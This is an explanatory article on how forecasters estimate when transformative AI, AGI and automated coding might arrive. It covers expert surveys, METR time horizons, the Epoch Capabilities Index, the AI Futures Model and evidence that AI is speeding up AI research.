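# How Forecasters Assess the Range of Outcomes from Transformative AI over Short Horizons

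## What are forecasters of transformative AI trying to predict?

AI forecasters put dates and probabilities on future progress in artificial intelligence and its effects on society. They include AI researchers, economists, policy analysts and experienced amateurs who compete on forecasting websites. Their central subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

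Until recently, most forecasts of transformative AI pointed to the middle of the century or later, but they have since moved much earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe this change in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organization RAND. They report that on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the middle forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. These dates refer to different things, so readers can compare them only if they know what each forecaster expects to arrive.

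### The milestones

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a broader term than AGI or superintelligence, since a collection of systems might remake the economy while lacking many human abilities. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, admitted on the organization's behalf that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The definition sets a very high bar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places both AI's effects on business and its use for mass surveillance far below it. To make the idea measurable, some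 forecasters substitute a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

AGI is defined by ability, as AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all non-physical work. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". They also list rival definitions based on the independent pursuit of goals, the automation of AI research, or scores on tests borrowed from human psychology. By one such set of scores, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, was 57% of the way to AGI.

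The large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which sets a stricter standard than AGI. Superintelligence, a higher standard still, means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Two surveys show how much the small print differs. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences, uses HLMI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked about feasibility and told respondents to ignore adoption. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, practised forecasters and the public, uses AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts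 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost up to five times as much as the human. It must also be on sale, and the panelists themselves decide by majority whether it exists. (A footnote to the same summary has a different version, with the top human performance as the mark to beat.)

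So a system that did all office work brilliantly at three times the price of a human would meet LEAP's ability and cost tests but fail ESPAI's on cost and physical work. LEAP's date is nevertheless slightly later, though its looser tests would suggest an earlier one. The median expert in LEAP gave 2050 in spring 2026, against 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI survey. The comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because the two groups of respondents differ and LEAP's date carries a condition explained below.

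In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The researchers could not explain the gap. People who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to give later dates, and only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A gap of almost seventy years between such similar questions is a good reason to distrust any arrival date quoted without its question.

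### Arrival, speed and outcome

ESPAI surveys researchers on three separate questions, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*: when AI will match human abilities, how fast it will progress, and what benefit or harm will follow. Public debate often conflates these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can refer to different events. A capability may first exist inside one company, then spread into products, and only later affect productivity or employment figures. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to get broad productivity gains from electrification. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, however, so past delays may be a poor guide. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its economic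 effect, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" and one of "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could both be right.

Speed refers to how quickly AI goes from human level to far superhuman, a period forecasters call "takeoff". Someone who expects human-level AI earlier may still expect a slower takeoff. For example, one forecaster might expect human-level AI in 2030 and a takeoff lasting ten years, while another might expect it in 2038 and a takeoff lasting only months.

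Outcome questions usually assume that the technology will arrive. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on a survey of machine learning researchers, reproduces the standard wording. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The question gives no date, so a respondent who puts 5% on "extremely bad" has not forecast a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2040, although people often quote such figures as if they were forecasts for a specific period.

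"Short horizon" here means roughly the next one to fifteen years, or up to about 2041. Some of the forecasts that matter for this period cover harm over a much longer one. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. If companies built systems in the early 2030s that humans could not control, the worst consequences might follow decades later, and a long window would include them. A long window also lets people who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive answer the same question about danger. However, nobody will be able to check the answers for a very long time, and a reader can't calculate the risk for the next fifteen years by dividing the century's figure evenly across the years.

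### How to read a probability forecast

A careful forecaster of arrival dates spreads probability over many years. Suppose someone gives the following chances for the year in which AGI arrives (the numbers are invented):

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 15% |
| 2029 | 25% | 40% |
| 2031 | 15% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2060 | 10% | 100% |

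The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2029. The *median* is the year in which the running total of probability reaches 50%, here 2031. The *mean* is the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, here late 2035. All three describe the same beliefs, but they differ because the distribution has a long tail. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it can arrive very late. If the forecaster moved the last 10% from 2060 to 2100, the mean would rise by four years, while the mode and median would not change. If that 10% stood for "never", the mean would be undefined. This is why forecasters of arrival dates usually report medians.

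Confusion between mode and median has led readers to misunderstand forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed written scenario, depicted superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Many readers thought this meant the forecasters considered it more likely than not to arrive by then. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later.

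In the same table, the running total reaches 25% in 2029 and 75% in 2035. These years are the *25% and 75% points*. Roughly half of the probability lies between them, so the gap shows how unsure the forecaster is. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, with 25% and 75% points of 2039 and 2065, which are 26 years apart.

"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group of people, and group forecasts can depend heavily on the method of combining answers. In ESPAI, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, which is not the middle respondent's date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* considers taking the median of the curves instead, which would change the numbers considerably, but the writer's confidence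 that this would be an improvement is "very low". The form of the question also affects the answers. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they had no evidence about which is more accurate.

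One test of probabilities like these is *calibration*. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could say "30%" every morning and be well calibrated. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

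Take a forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened, and 30% and 60% to two that did not:

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.49

Dividing by three gives an average of about 0.16. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and forecasters can expect the lowest score by reporting what they believe. A person who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by answering 80%, and 0.20 by answering 100%.

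*Superforecasters* are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, trace the word to early research on probability forecasts in geopolitics. Organizers now often recruit superforecasters alongside AI specialists, on the theory that skill at judging evidence and assigning probabilities carries over from one subject to another. It is uncertain how far it does. Tournament questions on subjects such as elections resolve within months and give a forecaster dozens of chances to learn from error, whereas AGI will arrive only once, if at all. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

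### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is a probability or estimate that assumes something else happens. Karger and colleagues used conditional forecasts to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. They described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both within each scenario and without assuming any of them. Without assuming a scenario, the median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group. Economists raised theirs to 3.5% when they assumed rapid progress.

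The rule that joins conditional forecasts to an overall one is the law of total probability:

P(outcome) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome given scenario)

Conditional forecasts can be combined into an overall forecast this way only if the scenarios do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, and puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20% respectively. The overall risk is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064, or 6.4%, and well over half of it comes from rapid progress, the least likely scenario. Another forecaster who accepts the same conditional risks but gives the three scenarios chances of 20%, 30% and 50% arrives at 11.7%. A third could also arrive at 11.7% by keeping the first forecaster's odds on the pace of progress but putting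 the risk under rapid progress at 46.5%. The main argument for asking conditional questions is that they show how the last two forecasters disagree about the likely pace of progress and the danger of rapid progress, even though their totals match. On long-run economic outcomes, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would come.

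The law also applies to LEAP's date, which is conditional. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the 2050 figure applies only if it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so the year by which AGI is as likely as not falls between the two. A headline that gives 2050 as the experts' even-odds date would be too early. This calculation is rough because it multiplies the median answers to separate questions, and no single expert need hold the combined view.

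### The evidence forecasters use

Forecasters base these estimates on four kinds of evidence. They extend measured trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, a few years forward. They survey researchers and repeatedly ask standing panels the same questions to see how opinion changes. They write scenarios that follow one possible course of events in enough detail for critics to find the weak steps. And they model research feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

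## How do forecasters project AI progress over the next few years?

Forecasters most often extend the trend in *time horizon*, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Leading models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, describes how researchers and businesspeople share the resulting chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce.

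### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of extreme values. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

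An AI system then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, while *h* and *β* are numbers fitted to each AI system. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls around that point. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Two horizons quoted for the same model without their success rates can therefore differ by a factor of ten.

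A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. A straight line on that chart means a constant doubling time, but its slope depends on the start date chosen. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, and a forecaster could defend any of the three.

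One explanation for the recent speed-up is that companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation and can no longer expand so quickly.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which gives METR's newest measurements, based on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, METR found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is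 about 3.6 months.

### How precise are the measurements?

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), a main author on the original paper, has complained that people overstate the precision of the numbers and read too much into them. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI works alone, and the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The human used for comparison is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee might finish the same job much sooner. A thousand one-hour problems also do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them.

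The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR staff have warned against taking the result literally, as Understanding AI reported, and one of them, David Rein, insisted that "extremely noisy" was no exaggeration. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

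In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. The horizon also fell, to nine hours, when the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though this record was strictly better than its real one. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened the fitted curve, extending it far into the long tasks.

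Errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include the uncertainty in those times. A systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

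Successive doublings of the time horizon may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had a horizon of an hour, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from crossing this easier range. That can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards.

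### From a trend to a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time. In May 2026, the best measured model had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If the target is a task that takes a person one work-year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 645, which is 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take about 37 months.

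| 80% horizon required | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 51 months (August 2030) |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 44 months (January 2030) | 60 months (May 2031) |

The earliest and latest dates in the table are nearly two years apart, and they differ only because of two judgment calls, about the doubling time and the horizon needed to automate software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group, the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027*, revised both in early 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and of the necessary horizon from three years to one. In the table, that is a move from the latest date (bottom right) to the earliest (top left).

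An error in the starting point usually matters less. If the true horizon in May was half as long, the forecast moves back by one doubling, or four months, but a larger error would matter more. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because its curve doesn't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length. Correcting for that would add 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace.

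The calculations so far have used a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to be quicker than the last, which they call *superexponential* growth. One reason is that AI may speed up the research that improves it. Another is that an AI able to do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-year horizon then arrives after 25 months instead of 37, the three-year horizon arrives only two months later, and the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. The exact target therefore matters much less, but the forecast depends heavily on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured.

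Past data do not establish which growth curve AI progress will follow. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data through March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. The reanalysis found that four shapes of growth, including a gently accelerating one, fit the data equally well but then diverge. Steady exponential growth would take the horizon past 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 (95% range), while the accelerating curve would do so between mid-2028 and early 2032.

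### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so forecasters who want a broader measure can turn to other benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and their scores no longer show which is better.

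Epoch's answer is to join many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Some models have taken both an older, easier benchmark and a newer, harder one, and their scores link the two. The calculation estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, along with a steepness *α* for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise:

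expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 142, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

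The formula also shows why forecasters should not extend benchmark scores in a straight line. Scores must stay between 0% and 100%, and Epoch AI's plots of real results show that they follow an S-shaped curve between those limits. Forecasters should instead convert the score *p* into *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line, α(C − D). If capability grows steadily, the log-odds rise by the same amount each year, so the odds of a correct answer multiply by a constant factor.

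Imagine a benchmark on which the best score was 2% one year and 5% the next:

| Year | Straight-line forecast | Log-odds forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% (observed) | 2% (observed) |
| 2 | 5% (observed) | 5% (observed) |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 26% |
| 5 | 14% | 47% |
| 6 | 17% | 70% |
| 7 | 20% | 86% |

A forecaster who extended a straight line through the scores would expect the benchmark to remain unsolved for decades. On a half-solved benchmark, the same method predicts progress that is too fast. If the score rose from 50% to 73% in a year, a straight line gives 96% for the next year and an impossible 119% for the one after, while a straight line in log-odds gives 88% and 95%. The log-odds forecast can also be wrong, because scores may never reach 95% on a test with errors in its answer key, and because the method assumes that capability will keep growing at the recent rate.

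*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses this approach to make simple forecasts and to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such measure can support claims about acceleration. Nobody knows whether ten ECI points at the bottom of the scale are as much of an improvement as ten at the top, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. On this view, the rate at which AI is improving depends partly on the chosen scale. The objection is weaker against forecasts of concrete outcomes, such as a score on a named test or the date when a company can do without its programmers.

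### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to forecast that last date. The group wanted to drop the assumption, built into simple extrapolation, that whatever drove past progress will keep growing as before. Its AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, tracks *effective compute*, the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. A company that doubles its training computation and triples its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. In the model, more effective compute produces AI that does more of the coding, which speeds up the search for better algorithms and so makes effective compute grow faster.

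The milestone is the *Automated Coder*, a narrower achievement than AGI. It is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. No one knows how much effective compute this takes, so the forecasters choose an anchor, a quantity they can estimate today. They work out how it rises with effective compute and judge what level it will have reached when the Automated Coder arrives. The original model used one anchor. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the number to three.

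The original anchor was METR's time horizon, which has the best measurements behind it, but Lifland and colleagues call its weaknesses "huge". They do not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people who disagree about superexponential growth get vastly different dates from it.

The forecasters now prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track uplift minus one and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

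The starting value is a weakness of this projection. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 estimated 4 times, but they may well overrate their own product. If the other two estimates stay the same, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time is no more certain. Estimates in the Anthropic surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months if taken literally. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

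*Revenue* is the third anchor. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, or about a year's progress at the current pace. Revenue is hard to fake and reflects what customers find useful, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing capacity a company devotes to customers instead of research. Forecasters also have to guess how much a company would be earning when it no longer needed its programmers.

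All three anchors gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each anchor and concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They also adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

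| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 10% and 90% points, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |
| Halstead | none given | none given | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |

The medians have moved later as well as earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030, so by December he had moved at least two years later. By April 2026 he had reversed most of that shift, and the group cited the strength of Opus 4.6, faster growth in METR's time horizons, and the commercial success of coding agents as reasons. It revised the forecasts again in November 2026, after new evidence about the speed of AI research.

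Every date in the August column assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. Regulation or a pause would make the dates later. The dates also depend on how the model is built. Kwa's simplified version, which METR published in February 2026, has only eight parameters and predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032. This milestone is broader than automated coding, which explains part of the difference from the group's dates.

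### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

The main objection to all of these forecasts is that benchmarks measure the kind of work that suits AI best. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning works best under the same conditions, so the tasks easiest to put in a benchmark are also the ones models have practised most effectively. METR acknowledges the problem. Its AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when judges assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

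METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model.

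In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between the time horizons expected from benchmark scores and those observed on AI companies' own research tasks, using data released by OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizon predicted from benchmark scores was 33 times the one OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times Google's. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

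The size of the gap is open to dispute. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from ECI scores. Critics have questioned this conversion. They have also suggested that Anthropic, which has published much less internal data, may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would never reach the 80% success rate used to measure an 80% horizon.

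Forecasters who expect rapid progress respond by pointing to revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in February 2026, nine months after its release, and the company's total had been growing about tenfold a year. Customers have messy projects and give incomplete instructions, so they would be unlikely to spend this much on a product that was good only at tests. This is strong evidence that AI has become useful outside benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it can work alone. A programmer can benefit greatly from an agent that fails half the time if someone catches the failures, but an Automated Coder would have to work without that person.

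The projected dates depend heavily on whether real-world horizons are growing as fast as benchmark ones. METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, at very different absolute levels, which gives some reason to think they are. If messy work follows the same pattern, a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would delay the dates by only about 20 months at the four-month pace. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers four months at one company, but slower growth would delay the dates far more than a fixed gap would. His figures imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks was about 12 minutes in autumn 2026. Growing from 12 minutes to one work-year takes 13.3 doublings, which would end in early 2031 if each took four months and in mid-2035 if each took eight.

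## How much is AI speeding up AI research, and what follows for the forecasts?

A constant doubling time is the wrong assumption if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, because each improvement then brings the next one sooner. Writers often call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. A research note from METR (2026) found that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce superexponential growth or to run without people. The note drops the term and focuses on how strong the feedback is. AI companies already use AI in their research, so some feedback exists, and the forecasts depend on its strength.

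### When does feedback accelerate progress?

Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, analysed what would happen if AI did all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed, so that progress came only from better software. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the one before.

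Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and the AI workforce doing it is twice as large. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns win and progress slows. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

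| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

In the top row, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than 21 months, so the formula must fail before then, when the software nears some physical limit or another resource runs out.

Computing power is the likeliest resource to run short, because researchers have to test their ideas and experiments need chips. The *Cobb-Douglas* function, the simplest formula economists use for production with two inputs, covers this case:

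research output = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

The weight of labour is α, a number between 0 and 1. If labour and compute have equal weight (α = ½), doubling the labour on the same chips raises output by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/α, or 2. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency would take 21% less time than the one before if labour were the only input, but 12% more time if compute had equal weight.

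Even Cobb-Douglas may overstate the effect of extra labour, since it implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a more general formula in which the two inputs can be easier or harder to substitute. In one version, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the output, and unlimited labour gives only twice the output. They fitted the formula in two ways to data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. One fit suggested that labour can readily replace compute and the other suggested that it cannot, so these data do not settle the question.

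Most of the AI researchers questioned for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. METR's note adds that shortages of data and of computing power for running AI systems could also slow progress. METR did not find the evidence for any constraint overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It found it hardest to estimate how much a more capable AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress.

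### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on that point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not test itself. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

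Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to capability scales applies here with some force, since defensible scales show anything from almost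 no acceleration to a near tripling of the pace of progress.

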